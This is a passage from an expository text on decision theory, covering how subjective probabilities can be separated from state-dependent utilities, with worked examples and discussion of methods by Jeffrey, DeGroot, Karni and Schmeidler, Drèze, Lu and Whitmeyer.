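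Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane find that under a weaker continuity condition, even this one representation can fail to exist. Suppose the trustees also adopt the rule that the middle prize is strictly better than a 10% chance of the best prize and strictly worse than a 40% chance. Hall is indifferent in the first comparison and Khan in the second, so neither fits the enlarged set of preferences. Every weighted average of the two fits, but its values vary with the state. These values vary very little when the average gives nearly all the weight to Hall, so Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane call such utilities "almost state-independent". For any tolerance, some probability-utility pair in the set gives each prize nearly the same value across a collection of states with probability nearly one.

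*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) describes state-independence axioms as the way to split a set of expected utilities into a set of probabilities and a set of utilities. Nau observes that axioms about preference provide no natural basis for two separate sets in which any probability can be paired with any utility. Such sets arise as a special case, when someone has assessed the probabilities and utilities independently from the start.

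### Jeffrey and Bolker's preferences among propositions

Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) lists two conditions for Savage's separation of states, acts and consequences: the person's act must not influence which state occurs, and the desirability of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it comes about or on her beliefs about it. Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treats acts, states and consequences as propositions, and a person prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that it is true. The cook with the doubtful sixth egg does not have to rank a six-egg omelette made with five good eggs, because no one could learn that a contradiction is true.

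Each proposition $X$ has a probability $P(X)$ and a desirability $V(X)$. A proposition can usually be true in several ways, and its desirability is their average, weighted by how probable they are. If $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true,

$$V(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)V(X)+P(Y)V(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}.$$

The person ranks propositions by $V$. Bolker proved a representation theorem for preferences of this kind, which assumes among other things that every proposition can be divided into finer ones without end. As Meacham and Weisberg mention in *Rejecting Representationalism*, the theorem that Jeffrey relies on does not guarantee a unique probability. A new pair fits the same preferences as the old one if

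$$P'(X)=P(X)\,[cV(X)+d],\qquad V'(X)=\frac{aV(X)+b}{cV(X)+d}.$$

The constants must make $ad-bc$ positive, $cV(X)+d$ positive for every proposition $X$ with positive probability, and $cV(T)+d$ equal to one, where $T$ is a proposition that is certain to be true. The last condition makes the new probability of $T$ equal to one.

To see why the new pair works, multiply its two parts together:

$$P'(X)V'(X)=aP(X)V(X)+bP(X).$$

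For propositions that exclude each other, both $P$ and the product $PV$ simply add up. The new probability and the new product are combinations of these two, so they also add up, and the averaging rule holds for the new pair. The order stays the same because

$$V'(X)-V'(Y)=\frac{(ad-bc)\,[V(X)-V(Y)]}{[cV(X)+d]\,[cV(Y)+d]},$$

and every factor apart from $V(X)-V(Y)$ is positive.

Gupta manages an open-air theatre. She cares only about whether the reviews of a new play will be good and whether the opening night will be dry. She considers the four combinations equally likely. In this example, $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$.

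| | Good, dry | Good, wet | Poor, dry | Poor, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Old desirability | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| New probability | 0.4375 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| New desirability | 0.857 | 0.4 | −0.667 | −6 |

Let $A$ be the proposition that the reviews will be good. In the old pair, $A$ has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, and poor reviews have a desirability of −1. In the new pair, $A$ has a probability of $0.4375+0.3125=0.75$ and a desirability of 2/3, and poor reviews have a desirability of −2. Gupta may think good and poor reviews equally likely and want good ones as much as she fears poor ones, or she may expect good reviews, be only moderately pleased by the prospect and dread poor ones.

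The change leaves all of Gupta's preferences the same, including the ties. With the old pair, news of a dry night has a desirability of $(1.5-0.5)/2=0.5$, the same as news that the reviews will be good and the night wet. With the new pair, both have a desirability of 0.4. The reviews and the weather are independent in the old pair, but in the new pair good reviews have a probability of 0.7 if the night is dry and 0.83 if it is wet. Gupta's preferences therefore don't settle whether she thinks the reviews are independent of the weather.

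An observer still knows more about Gupta than the clinic manager knows about Adams. In state-by-state rescaling, the multiplier for each state can be any positive number, but in Gupta's case it is $cV(X)+d$, a straight-line function of desirability. Two equally desirable propositions therefore have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities is fixed. A proposition that Gupta would be neither pleased nor sorry to learn keeps its probability. For example, the proposition that either everything will go well or everything will go badly has a probability of 0.5 in both pairs.

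The limits on desirability also limit the probabilities. For Gupta, no proposition has a desirability above 1.5 or below −1.5. With $d=1$, the probability of good reviews is $0.5(1+c)$, and the multipliers stay positive only if $c$ lies between −2/3 and 2/3, so this probability must lie between 1/6 and 5/6. Adams's records, by contrast, are consistent with any probability of disease strictly between 0 and 1.

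As the best prospects get better and the worst get worse, the range for $c$ shrinks. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, any nonzero $c$ would make some multiplier negative, so $c=0$ and $d=1$. The probability is then unique, and only the zero and the unit of desirability are free, as in Savage's theory. If desirability has a limit at only one end, the indeterminacy returns, but nonzero values of $c$ can then have only one sign.

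This is a demanding way to obtain a unique probability, because it requires that for any good prospect there is another a million times as good, and for any bad one another a million times as bad. No finite record of choices could confirm that, and some theories of preference exclude it. In Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's theory of incomplete preferences, for example, every utility that agrees with a person's preferences is bounded. The other remedy is to add a different kind of evidence, such as the person's own comparison of how likely two propositions are.

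### Whether one of the pairs is the true one

Gupta's preferences are consistent with a probability of 0.5 for good reviews and also with one of 0.75. Theorists disagree about whether she has one real opinion that her preferences fail to show, and about whether the answer matters for a theory of choice.

In his own theory, Nau sets the utility of the best prize at 1 and the utility of the worst at 0 in every state, and then calls the weight of a state its probability. He calls this assignment of equal utilities arbitrary and says that no one should take the result for the "true" probability of the person whose preferences it represents. He finds the same arbitrariness in Savage's definition and in Anscombe and Aumann's. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane drew a similar lesson from the example of dollars and yen, that a probability obtained from preferences has a meaning only together with a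 utility scale. Saying that Flores gives a rate of 100 yen a probability of one third is incomplete without the scale, just as a distance is incomplete without a unit.

This seems right for someone who only has to choose, or to predict another person's choices, because Rubin's weights contain everything that a decision requires. But the weights are not enough for someone who needs the probability or the utility separately, like the hospital planner or the surgeon's wife, who asks him about her chances. Nau denies that preferences for money and goods can reveal true probabilities, but he allows that people can state them, so the surgeon can still tell his wife.

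Edi Karni has kept belief in the theory while accepting that ordinary preferences among acts do not determine what a person believes. He and Schmeidler write that a decision-maker's subjective probability is "implicit" in the function that ranks her acts, although many probabilities fit that function. They define a null state by belief, as one that she is sure won't occur. Savage's theory does not distinguish such a state from one in which all prizes would be worth the same to her.

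The distinction between probability and utility is hard to give up. If one traveller is sure her ship won't sink and another is sure hers will, but neither cares what happens to her money if she drowns, they may make identical bets. Someone who thinks a probability is only a coefficient in a ranking of bets has to say that the travellers have the same opinion about their ships, even though only one of them is too worried to sleep.

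An economist committed to revealed preference can reply that a difference no choice could show has no place in a science of choice. Karni and Schmeidler suggest an answer in their response to Arrow, where they write that his claim that tastes and beliefs cannot be separated depends on which kinds of behaviour the theorist considers. The second traveller would pay to cancel her ticket, which is also a choice, though not a bet on a fixed set of states. If such wider evidence exists, the difference is unobservable only in a particular record, such as the clinic's, and that is no reason to deny that there is anything to observe.

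Meacham and Weisberg object to defining belief by preference. They accept that a person who satisfies the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with a certain probability, but they point out that a cash machine can also be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. If Sherlock Holmes satisfied all the axioms and then acquired Moriarty's beliefs and values without any change in his preferences, the theorem would assign him the same probability as before, even though that probability would no longer describe what he believes.

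They then ask what could connect the probability in the theorem with the person's state of mind. If the connection is an empirical claim, they think the evidence is against it. People regularly violate the axioms in experiments, and other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict their choices better. Belief is also connected with fear, anger, memory and perception, so it would be odd to let preference alone define it. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. If the connection is a matter of definition, it can't be false, but the defined quantity may have little to do with what anyone meant by belief. Defining belief this way also makes the advice to maximise expected utility empty, because everyone who has such "beliefs" already follows it.

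Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue for a similar conclusion with the example of a Zen monk who has opinions about the scene in front of him but no preferences. If probabilities were features of preferences, he would have no probabilities. They propose to treat degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no further definition. The monk is an extreme version of Baccelli's election expert, whose bets are a poor guide to what she believes about the candidate she detests.

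These arguments count strongly against the view that belief is simply whatever number a representation theorem delivers. They count less against Nau, who says that the number is not the true probability, and they do not undermine a definition adopted for a limited purpose. For example, the probability that Karni and Schmeidler later defined for studying investors is useful in finance whether or not it matches anyone's opinion. Rubin's theory is more vulnerable than its modest assumptions suggest, because its sixth axiom is equivalent to the sure-thing principle, which people violate in well-known experiments. Real people may therefore not have a consistent set of weights, let alone a probability contained in them.

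Meacham and Weisberg's position also has a drawback. If belief is a psychological state with many causes and effects, psychology has to find out what Adams thinks, and no theorem guarantees an exact answer. They accept this, and regard degrees of belief as theoretical notions that developed from the everyday idea of confidence and still need serious empirical work. On that view, there may be a fact about whether Adams's prior is nearer to 0.1 or to 0.5, because what surprises her and what she tells a colleague could fit one better than the other, but perhaps none about whether it is 0.10 or 0.11.

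People who believe in a true prior also disagree about whether its owner knows it. Wechsler contrasts Rubin with Bruno de Finetti on this point. Rubin sometimes wrote of "true" priors, and thought that a person who follows his axioms has an exact utility that she does not know and might need an infinitely fast computer to work out. He therefore worried about how badly a decision could go wrong if someone's declared prior is not her true one. De Finetti wrote that a person's prior probabilities express her own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself". The manager could learn Adams's prior by unlocking the drawer and reading the card if de Finetti is right, but Adams may have honestly written down the wrong number if Rubin is.

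## What further evidence separates belief from loss

Suppose the manager asks each doctor whether the next patient is more likely to be ill or healthy. Adams says healthy, and Baker says the two are equally likely. Their answers distinguish the two doctors, which no number of treatment records could do.

The answers help because they concern probability alone. Choices among acts depend only on the product of probability and loss, so an observer can separate the two only with evidence about one of them, or evidence in which they combine differently. Theorists have proposed several sources of such evidence, all of which require assumptions that the observer can't fully check.

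### Comparing events directly

The statistician Morris DeGroot started from comparisons like these in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970). Savage had defined "more likely" through bets, but DeGroot left the phrase undefined. He asked what follows if a person can judge, for any two events, whether one is more likely or both are equally likely.

He requires the comparisons to be consistent. No event may be judged less likely than an impossible one. If a person thinks rain at least as likely as snow and fog at least as likely as hail, she must also think "rain or fog" at least as likely as "snow or hail", provided that rain and fog can't occur together and neither can snow and hail. A further condition deals with infinite sequences of events.

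These rules alone don't determine a probability distribution. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of events, built from five states, that obeys rules of this kind but agrees with no probability distribution. Many other finite rankings agree with more than one. DeGroot therefore adds a random quantity that the person considers uniform between 0 and 1, such as the resting place of a well-balanced pointer on a dial. Adams thinks the disease is more likely than the pointer stopping in the first 5% of the dial, but less likely than it stopping in the first 20%. She thinks the disease is exactly as likely as the pointer stopping in the first 10%, so her probability for the disease is 0.1. DeGroot proves that exactly one probability distribution agrees with all her comparisons.

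These comparisons involve no prizes, so rescaling the losses can't offset a change in her answers. The manager can then work out the losses from the records, which show that illness and health carry equal weight in Adams's decisions. Dividing those weights by the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 gives losses in the ratio of nine to one.

Many economists object that a statement is not a choice. Baccelli notes that the strict method of revealed preference does not admit verbal reports as evidence. Adams has no particular reason to answer carefully, and she may have a reason to slant her answer, such as not wanting to seem complacent about the disease. Paying her for accuracy would turn the answer into a bet, and the value of the payment might then depend on the state.

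Checking Adams's answers against DeGroot's rules won't detect every misreported belief, even if careless answers eventually contradict each other. If Adams always reported the probabilities that would justify her decisions under equal losses, she would give Baker's prior, which is consistent. The manager therefore has to trust that Adams is reporting what she believes.

### Choices under imagined chances

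Karni and Schmeidler wanted evidence closer to choice. In their 1980 theory, a person has preferences among horse lotteries, as in Anscombe and Aumann's theory, and also among lotteries over pairs of prize and state, such as "a dollar, in state 2". Her preferences among horse lotteries depend on how likely she thinks each state is, but a lottery over pairs specifies the chances of the states, so her own opinion about them plays no role.

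The simplest question of this kind is whether someone would rather be in state 1 with an extra dollar or in state 2 with an extra dollar. Suppose Flores, who bet on the exchange rate, is indifferent between these, and also between the two states when she receives nothing. Then a dollar adds the same amount to her utility in both states, and her dollar bets show how likely she thinks one state is compared with the other. If she gives the same answers about yen instead, the observer should use her yen bets.

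An observer also has to ask how the person values each state without the dollar. The husband in Aumann's example would much rather have a dollar and a living wife than a dollar and a dead one, but that preference is about his wife and doesn't show how useful money would be to him in either case.

To find that out, the observer asks him to suppose that his wife's chance of surviving is exactly 0.2, and asks whether he would rather win 100 dollars if she lives or if she dies. In the earlier example, the money is worth 100 units of utility to him if she lives and 25 if she dies. The two bets are therefore worth $0.2\times100=20$ and $0.8\times25=20$, so he is indifferent. The observer concludes that money is worth four times as much to him if she lives. His actual bets implied a probability of 0.8 that she lives, or odds of four to one. Dividing by four gives even odds, so he believes her probability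 of surviving is 0.5.

The general proof has the same structure. As in Anscombe and Aumann's proof, the order, independence and continuity axioms for horse lotteries yield a number $w(x,s)$ for each prize $x$ in each state $s$. This number combines the person's belief and value. Her preferences among lotteries over prize-state pairs obey the same axioms and yield a utility $u(x,s)$. Since those lotteries can shift probability from one state to another, this utility has the same zero and unit in every state.

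Karni and Schmeidler then add a consistency axiom. Roughly, if two horse lotteries differ only in state $s$, the person must rank them in the same order as the corresponding lotteries over pairs. Within a state, $w$ and $u$ therefore rank all lotteries over prizes alike, so they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant:

$$w(x,s)=c_s\,u(x,s)+d_s.$$

The constants $d_s$ don't affect any choice among horse lotteries. The factors $c_s$ are what remains of $w$ after the observer has taken out the utility, and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities:

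$$\pi(s)=\frac{c_s}{\sum_t c_t}.$$

For a state that the person is sure won't occur, $c_s$ is zero. A second man may make the same bets as the husband because he thinks his own wife has an 80% chance of surviving and values money equally whether or not she survives. His hypothetical choices distinguish him from the husband.

| | Husband | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 100 dollars in actual bets, if she lives and if she dies | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
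| Chance of survival at which he doesn't mind which bet he holds | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of 100 dollars in hypothetical choices, if she lives and if she dies | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Scale factors | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

To show that only one probability distribution fits a person's preferences, Karni and Schmeidler suppose that two do. One distribution must then give a higher probability than the other to some first state and a lower probability to some second state. They construct two acts, one with a better chance of a good prize in the first state and the other with a better chance of one in the second, and adjust the chances so that the person would be indifferent between the acts under one distribution but not under the other. Her actual preference between the acts can fit only one of the distributions.

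*State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, includes a theorem of the same kind that uses lotteries over prize-state pairs. In 2016, Karni and Schmeidler published a more general version of their own result, in which the axioms are necessary and sufficient for the representation.

In Karni and Schmeidler's theory, the probability is unique only among states in which the person prefers some prizes to others. Savage's theorem assigns probability zero to a victory by the candidate the election expert detests, whereas their theory allows any probability from zero up to, but not including, one. This is less precise but less misleading, because her bets give no information about how likely she thinks his victory is. But if she would care about the money when imagining that he has won, yet ignores payouts on his victory when she actually bets, the theory does conclude that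 she is sure he will lose.

### Whether people can answer such questions

Some of these comparisons are easy to make. Karni and Schmeidler describe a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or on television. Before he hears the forecast, he may know that he will go only if the chance of rain is below 10%. He can therefore say what he would do if the forecast were 15%. That choice is between two lotteries with the same chance of rain.

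Sitting in the stadium in the rain is harder to compare with watching at home in the sun, because nobody ever has that choice. Karni and Schmeidler admit the difficulty but think people can make the comparison. They point out that people often choose between different chances of the same state. Someone who cancels a flight because of bad weather and travels by land changes his chances of a long life, and so shows how he ranks two lotteries with different chances of one. They add that Savage's constant acts are open to the same complaint about impossible choices.

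The theory has one advantage over Savage's: it lets the available prizes differ from state to state, so the husband need not rank an act that brings his wife back to life. Peter Hammond started from the same problem in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997). He argued that it makes no sense to assume the same consequences in every state when there is a risk of death or serious injury. His method uses decision trees with hypothetical probabilities for the states, and even hypothetical choices of those probabilities. A consequence that can occur in more than one state has the same utility in each.

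Peter Fishburn's earlier theory, from 1973, compared acts conditional on events. As Karni and Schmeidler explain, it didn't allow every consequence in one event to be better than every consequence in another, mutually exclusive event. A man buying life insurance may well prefer every outcome in which he lives to every outcome in which he dies, so the theory didn't cover one of the main cases that prompted Karni and Schmeidler's work.

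A person may also be unable to set aside what she believes. This matters particularly for the version of the theory proposed in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983), which requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Suppose the observer tells the husband to imagine that his wife's chance of survival is 0.2, but he can't imagine one below 0.3. His imagined bets on her survival and her death then have weights in the ratio of $0.3\times4$ to $0.7\times1$. The observer divides these by 0.2 and 0.8, concludes that money is worth about 6.9 times as much to him if his wife lives, and infers that his actual probability of her survival is about 0.37, when it is 0.5.

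If the observer asks about only one imagined distribution, the husband's answers can't show her whether the relative value of money to him changes with the chances. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) makes a related criticism, that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique result. The paper finds that a developed form of Karni and Schmeidler's original system does guarantee one. If the observer can ask the husband about many chances, she can check whether money has the same relative value to him under all of them.

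### Actions that change the chances

Jacques Drèze, the economist who printed Aumann's letter, looked for evidence in real choices. In 1961 he began with an assumption in Anscombe and Aumann's theory that later readers often overlook. The theory assumes that if a coin toss will decide which of two bets on a horse race a person holds, she doesn't care whether the toss comes before or after the race. Drèze observed that she might prefer the toss to come first if she could then influence the race.

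*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion or advise against it. Her advice can move his chance of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. A coin toss decides whether she wins 100 dollars if he is promoted or 100 dollars if he isn't. If she sees the toss before she gives her advice, and thinks only of the money, she can make her chance of winning 3/4 in either case. If she sees it afterwards, her overall chance is 1/2 whatever she advises. A preference for seeing the toss first therefore suggests that she thinks she has some influence. Economists call such cases moral hazard, by analogy with a homeowner who takes less care once he has fire insurance.

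Influence helps because rescaling requires the same total for all acts. Let $\pi_a(s)$ be the person's probability for state $s$ if she takes action $a$, and rescale her probabilities by $c_s$ as before. The new probabilities under action $a$ add up to one only after division by

$$m_a=\sum_s c_s\,\pi_a(s).$$

When all acts shared the same probabilities, this number was the same for all of them and could not affect the ranking. Now the rescaled expected utility of an act is the old one divided by $m_a$, so the ranking generally changes unless $m_a$ is the same for every action. With two states, and two actions that give the first state probabilities $p$ and $p'$, that would require

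$$(c_1-c_2)(p-p')=0.$$

If the action makes any difference to the probabilities, $c_1$ must equal $c_2$, and then rescaling changes nothing.

More states require more ways to influence them. Baccelli gives an example with three probability distributions over three states. As an illustration, each distribution could belong to a different treatment for an injured knee.

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No recovery |
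|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Exercises | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Surgery | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Rest, rescaled | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exercises, rescaled | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Surgery, rescaled | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The last three rows come from multiplying the columns of the first three by 2, 1 and 2/3. Each new row adds up to one, so a patient with these beliefs and the matching utilities would make the same choices. The three treatments don't identify the patient's beliefs because the probabilities for exercises are the average of those for rest and surgery, so they add no restriction. Baccelli proves that the probabilities are unique if there are as many linearly independent distributions as states, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If the distributions for exercises and surgery were instead (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5), no rescaling would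 work.

This proof also needs an assumption that earlier writers left unstated. The value of a prize may depend on the state, but it must do so in the same way for every act. If the multipliers could differ between acts, the observer would face the original problem again for each act. Baccelli argues that both Drèze's solution and Karni and Schmeidler's would fail without this assumption.

He also disputes Drèze's view that influence is necessary. Some people can't influence the states but still don't assign them a single probability. A cautious bettor may think the chance of rain lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and judge every bet by the probability least favourable to it, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. She puts the chance of rain at 0.25 when judging a bet on rain and at 0.75 when judging a bet on dry weather. Her probabilities therefore vary from act to act, and the same theorem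 can apply to her.

Baccelli's result does little to separate belief from loss for a Bayesian with one fixed prior, since her probabilities never vary with the bet. When probabilities do vary, an observer can mistake the reason. Drèze's model predicts the same bets as a model of an optimist who has no influence on the outcome but judges every bet by the most favourable of several priors. Someone who bets as though the odds will shift in her favour may be planning to write a recommendation that would shift them, or may only be hopeful.

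### Karni's bets that compensate for the outcome

Drèze needed lotteries with known chances, and his observer could not see what the person did to influence the states. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* does not need such lotteries but assumes that the observer can see the person's actions. The person may receive a signal before choosing an action and a bet. In one of Karni's examples, a man has a blood test for cholesterol, decides whether to diet and exercise, and buys insurance that pays according to his later health.

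The central idea is a constant-utility bet, whose payments exactly offset the direct effect of each outcome on the person. Suppose that a heart attack lowers the man's utility by 50 units. If his cholesterol is high, a diet lowers his chance of an attack from 0.3 to 0.1, which is worth $0.2\times50=10$ units to him. If it is normal, the diet lowers the chance from 0.05 to 0.04, worth half a unit. The test result therefore affects whether he will put up with the diet. If he had insurance that fully compensated him for an attack, only the trouble of dieting would matter, so the result would make no difference and he wouldn't pay anything for the test.

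The observer can thus look for payments at which the test result stops affecting how strongly he prefers one action to another. Suppose she finds two such bets. One pays nothing if he stays well and 200,000 dollars if he has an attack, and the other pays 10,000 dollars if he stays well and 230,000 if he has an attack. Moving from the first bet to the second must add the same utility whether or not he has an attack, so the extra 30,000 dollars after an attack is worth as much to him as the extra 10,000 dollars without one. This gives her a difference between prizes that is worth the same in every state, which Savage could only assume, and she can use it to measure his probabilities.

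We can thus test from people's choices whether a fixed sum of money has constant utility. However, the method requires enough compensating bets to match every other bet in value. Some sum may compensate the man for a heart attack he survives, but perhaps no payment to his family would leave him as well off dead as alive. Karni sets such cases aside. The method also requires that the person can affect the probability of every outcome in some way. A doctor can't affect whether a patient walking into the clinic already has the disease, so neither Karni's method nor Drèze's would reveal Adams's prior for it, though they might reveal her beliefs about the results of treatment.

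Baccelli remarks that economists who study moral hazard usually assume that observing the actions is impossible or too costly. He also argues that influence over the states is not, in general, enough to solve the problem of state-dependent utility.

An employer can attribute the wrong probabilities and utilities to a worker, just as an insurer can to a client. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) shows that an employer who does so may design an incentive contract that leads the worker to act against the employer's interest.

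### Choice frequencies under different information

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proposes changing people's information instead of their available actions. The observer records how often a person makes each choice but does not see the signals the person receives. Lu shows that choice frequencies under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both the person's beliefs and a utility that may vary by state. If the observer knows how the signals depend on the states, one level is enough.

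The method uses the fact that a Bayesian's posteriors must average to her prior. A doctor who expected a test to raise, on average, her probability that a patient is ill should already have raised it. Suppose a test is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. A positive result has the same effect as the fever in the earlier example, and a negative one lowers Baker's probability to 0.25 and Adams's to 0.036. Baker expects half of the tests to be positive, while Adams expects a fraction of $0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25=0.3$.

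The manager can't see either doctor's posterior, but she could learn their posteriors apart from the rescaling by observing how they respond to treatments with milder or harsher side effects. She could also count how often each posterior occurs.

| | Average posterior with Baker's prior and loss | Average posterior with Adams's prior and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tests are positive | 0.50 | 0.14 |
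| Three tenths are positive | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average needed to match the prior | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If half the tests are positive, only Baker's pair passes, and if 30% are positive, only Adams's does. The manager didn't need to know how accurate the test was, because she compared choices made after the test with choices made without it. The choices made without the test show the prior separately from the rescaling.

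This works for any number of states. Let $q(s)$ be the posterior under one pair and $q'(s)$ the posterior after rescaling by $c_s$. Dividing each new probability by its multiplier and adding up gives

$$\sum_s\frac{q'(s)}{c_s}=\frac{1}{\sum_s c_s\,q(s)}.$$

For both pairs to be possible, the averages of $q$ and $q'$ must each stay the same when the person receives better information. The average of the left side would then stay the same too. The sum $\sum_s c_s q(s)$ on the right also keeps its average, but better information spreads it out, and spreading out a positive number raises the average of its reciprocal. For example, 1 has a reciprocal of 1, while 0.5 and 1.5 have reciprocals that average 1.33. Only one of the pairs can therefore be right, unless the extra information never changes the sum. The sum never changes if the multipliers are all equal, but then the two pairs have the same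 probabilities.

This argument works because the manager assumes that signals occur as often as the doctor expects. Without that assumption, the earlier finding still applies, and no amount of data can separate two people who differ only by rescaling. If Adams wrongly believes that 10% of patients are ill when half of them are, half of her tests will be positive, and the manager will give her Baker's prior. The method therefore takes the prior partly from how often signals actually occur. It is most convincing for people who have made the same kind of decision many times and have learned how often each signal comes up. Even then, they must interpret the signals correctly, and their losses must stay the same when their information changes.

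Lu suggests using the method to look for bias in hiring, lending and medical advice. A lender may turn down one group of applicants more often either because she expects them to default or because she minds their defaults more. Both explanations can fit her decisions at one level of information, but they predict different changes in those decisions when she gets more information, such as credit scores.

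### What a ranking of tests can show

*Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer, 2024) examines whether asking people which information they would like works as well as observing how they use it. An observer knows a person's prior but not her available actions or her utilities. He learns how she ranks a finite number of experiments, meaning sources of information such as medical tests.

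Suppose other findings have raised Baker's probability of disease for one patient to 0.7. He treats above 0.5, so his expected loss is 0.3, the probability that the patient is healthy. A test that would move his probability to 0.6 or 0.8, with equal chances, is worthless to him because he would treat in either case. A test that would move it to 0.4 or 1, again with equal chances, reduces his expected loss to $(0.4+0)/2=0.2$ because he would send the patient home after the first result. An observer who finds out which tests Baker considers worthless can locate the probability at which he switches from sending patients home to treating them.

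Whitmeyer proves that some finite set of rankings of experiments can always identify every action worth taking at some belief, though not its name, and the beliefs at which it is best. Rankings alone can't determine the size of the utilities, because doubling every utility leaves the rankings unchanged. If the observer also learns how much better some experiments are than others in units of utility, a finite number of these differences identifies the whole utility function, except for an amount in each state that is the same for every action.

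When the prior is unknown, the same evidence fits any prior that gives every state a positive probability. Adams changes her mind at a probability of 0.1 and Baker at 0.5, but both do so when the findings are as common among the ill as among the healthy, and they rank all tests alike. Knowing how much utility each test is worth doesn't help the observer, because for every such prior some utility function gives the tests exactly those values. He can therefore recover what a person values from the tests she wants only if he gets the prior from somewhere else. Lu's method avoids this problem because the observer also sees how often the signals occur.

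### Correcting for an expert's other interests

Someone who needs a flood forecast by Friday is unlikely to run any of these procedures in full. Kadane and Winkler's 1988 analysis suggests a more practical approach, in which an analyst who knows something about an expert's other stakes in the event adjusts for them.

Let $r$ be the probability that a proper scoring rule leads the expert to report, and let $v_A$ and $v_N$ again be the value to her of a unit of payment if the event occurs and if it doesn't. Her actual probability $p$ satisfies

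$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{v_N}{v_A}.$$

If the hydrologist on the flood plain reports 0.31 and money would be four times as useful to her after a flood, her actual probability is about 0.1. If the analyst knows only that the ratio is between two and five, the hydrologist's probability lies between 0.08 and 0.18, which may be precise enough to decide whether to strengthen a dam.

The analyst could also remove the outside interest. The vineyard owner priced a small bet on hail at one third because hail would halve her wealth. If someone gave her free insurance for the full 50,000 dollars, an extra dollar would be worth the same to her whether or not it hailed, and her price would fall to 0.2. Insurance wouldn't help with Aumann's husband, because his enjoyment of money depends on his wife and not on how much he has.

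An analyst could also consult people with opposite interests. A merchant who sells nets against hail might have 100,000 dollars if it hails and 50,000 if it doesn't. If he shared the vineyard owner's probability of 0.2 and her logarithmic utility, he would price the bet at 0.11. An analyst who assumed that the two assigned the same probability to hail could conclude that this probability lay between his price of 0.11 and her price of 0.33.

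An analyst can often use the expert's circumstances to make a reasonable guess about how the value of money varies from state to state, and even a rough guess lets these corrections give a useful range. This answers the complaint that the corrections only work for an analyst who already knows how the value varies, and so has no problem to solve. But if the guess is wrong, the range may be wrong too, and the expert's answers to the scoring rule can't show whether the guess is right.

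| Method | Evidence required | Assumptions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing events | Statements about which event is more likely, including events on a dial that the person considers uniform | She reports what she believes |
| Imagined chances | Choices among horse lotteries and among lotteries over pairs of prize and state | She can set aside her own beliefs, and values prizes as she would in real choices |
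| Influence that the observer can't see (Drèze) | Bets on events that she can influence, with some known chances | She has enough different ways to influence the states, and the act itself doesn't change what prizes are worth in each state |
| Influence that the observer can see (Karni) | Choices of actions and bets after different signals | Payments can compensate for every outcome, and she can affect the probability of each |
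| Varied information (Lu) | Choice frequencies at two levels of information, or at one level if the observer knows how signals depend on states | Signals occur as often as she expects, and her losses don't change with her information |
| Ranking experiments (Whitmeyer) | Rankings of tests, some differences in their value, and her prior | The prior is correct, since the rankings can't test it |
| Correcting paid reports | A report under a proper scoring rule, and facts about the expert's other interests | The analyst has a sound estimate of how the value of money varies with the event |

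## Measuring priors and costs in human decisions

Unlike the clinic's manager, psychologists in a laboratory can decide how often each state occurs and set the penalty for each error. Signal detection theory, which describes how people detect faint signals in noise, shows how much this control helps.

A listener hears a burst of noise on every trial and must say whether it contains a faint tone. If she says yes to noise alone, she makes a false alarm, and if she says no to a tone, she misses it. Write $S$ for a tone and $N$ for noise alone. She should say yes when the likelihood ratio of what she heard is greater than

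$$\beta=\frac{\pi(N)}{\pi(S)}\times\frac{L(N,\text{yes})-L(N,\text{no})}{L(S,\text{no})-L(S,\text{yes})}.$$

This is the same as the doctors' rule, except that correct answers may also have losses or rewards. The optimal criterion $\beta$ is the prior odds against a tone multiplied by a ratio of payoffs.

To measure a listener's criterion, the psychologist usually assumes that each sound produces a sensation $x$ with a normal distribution of variance 1, whose mean is 0 for noise and $d$ for a tone. The listener then says yes when

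$$x>\frac{d}{2}+\frac{\ln\beta}{d}.$$

If she says yes on 27.5% of the trials with a tone and 5.5% of those without, then $d$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 3. She may think that a quarter of the trials contain a tone and mind the two errors equally, or she may think that half do and mind a false alarm three times as much as a miss. More trials would not show which explanation is right, because $\beta$ is one number that depends on two unknown ratios.

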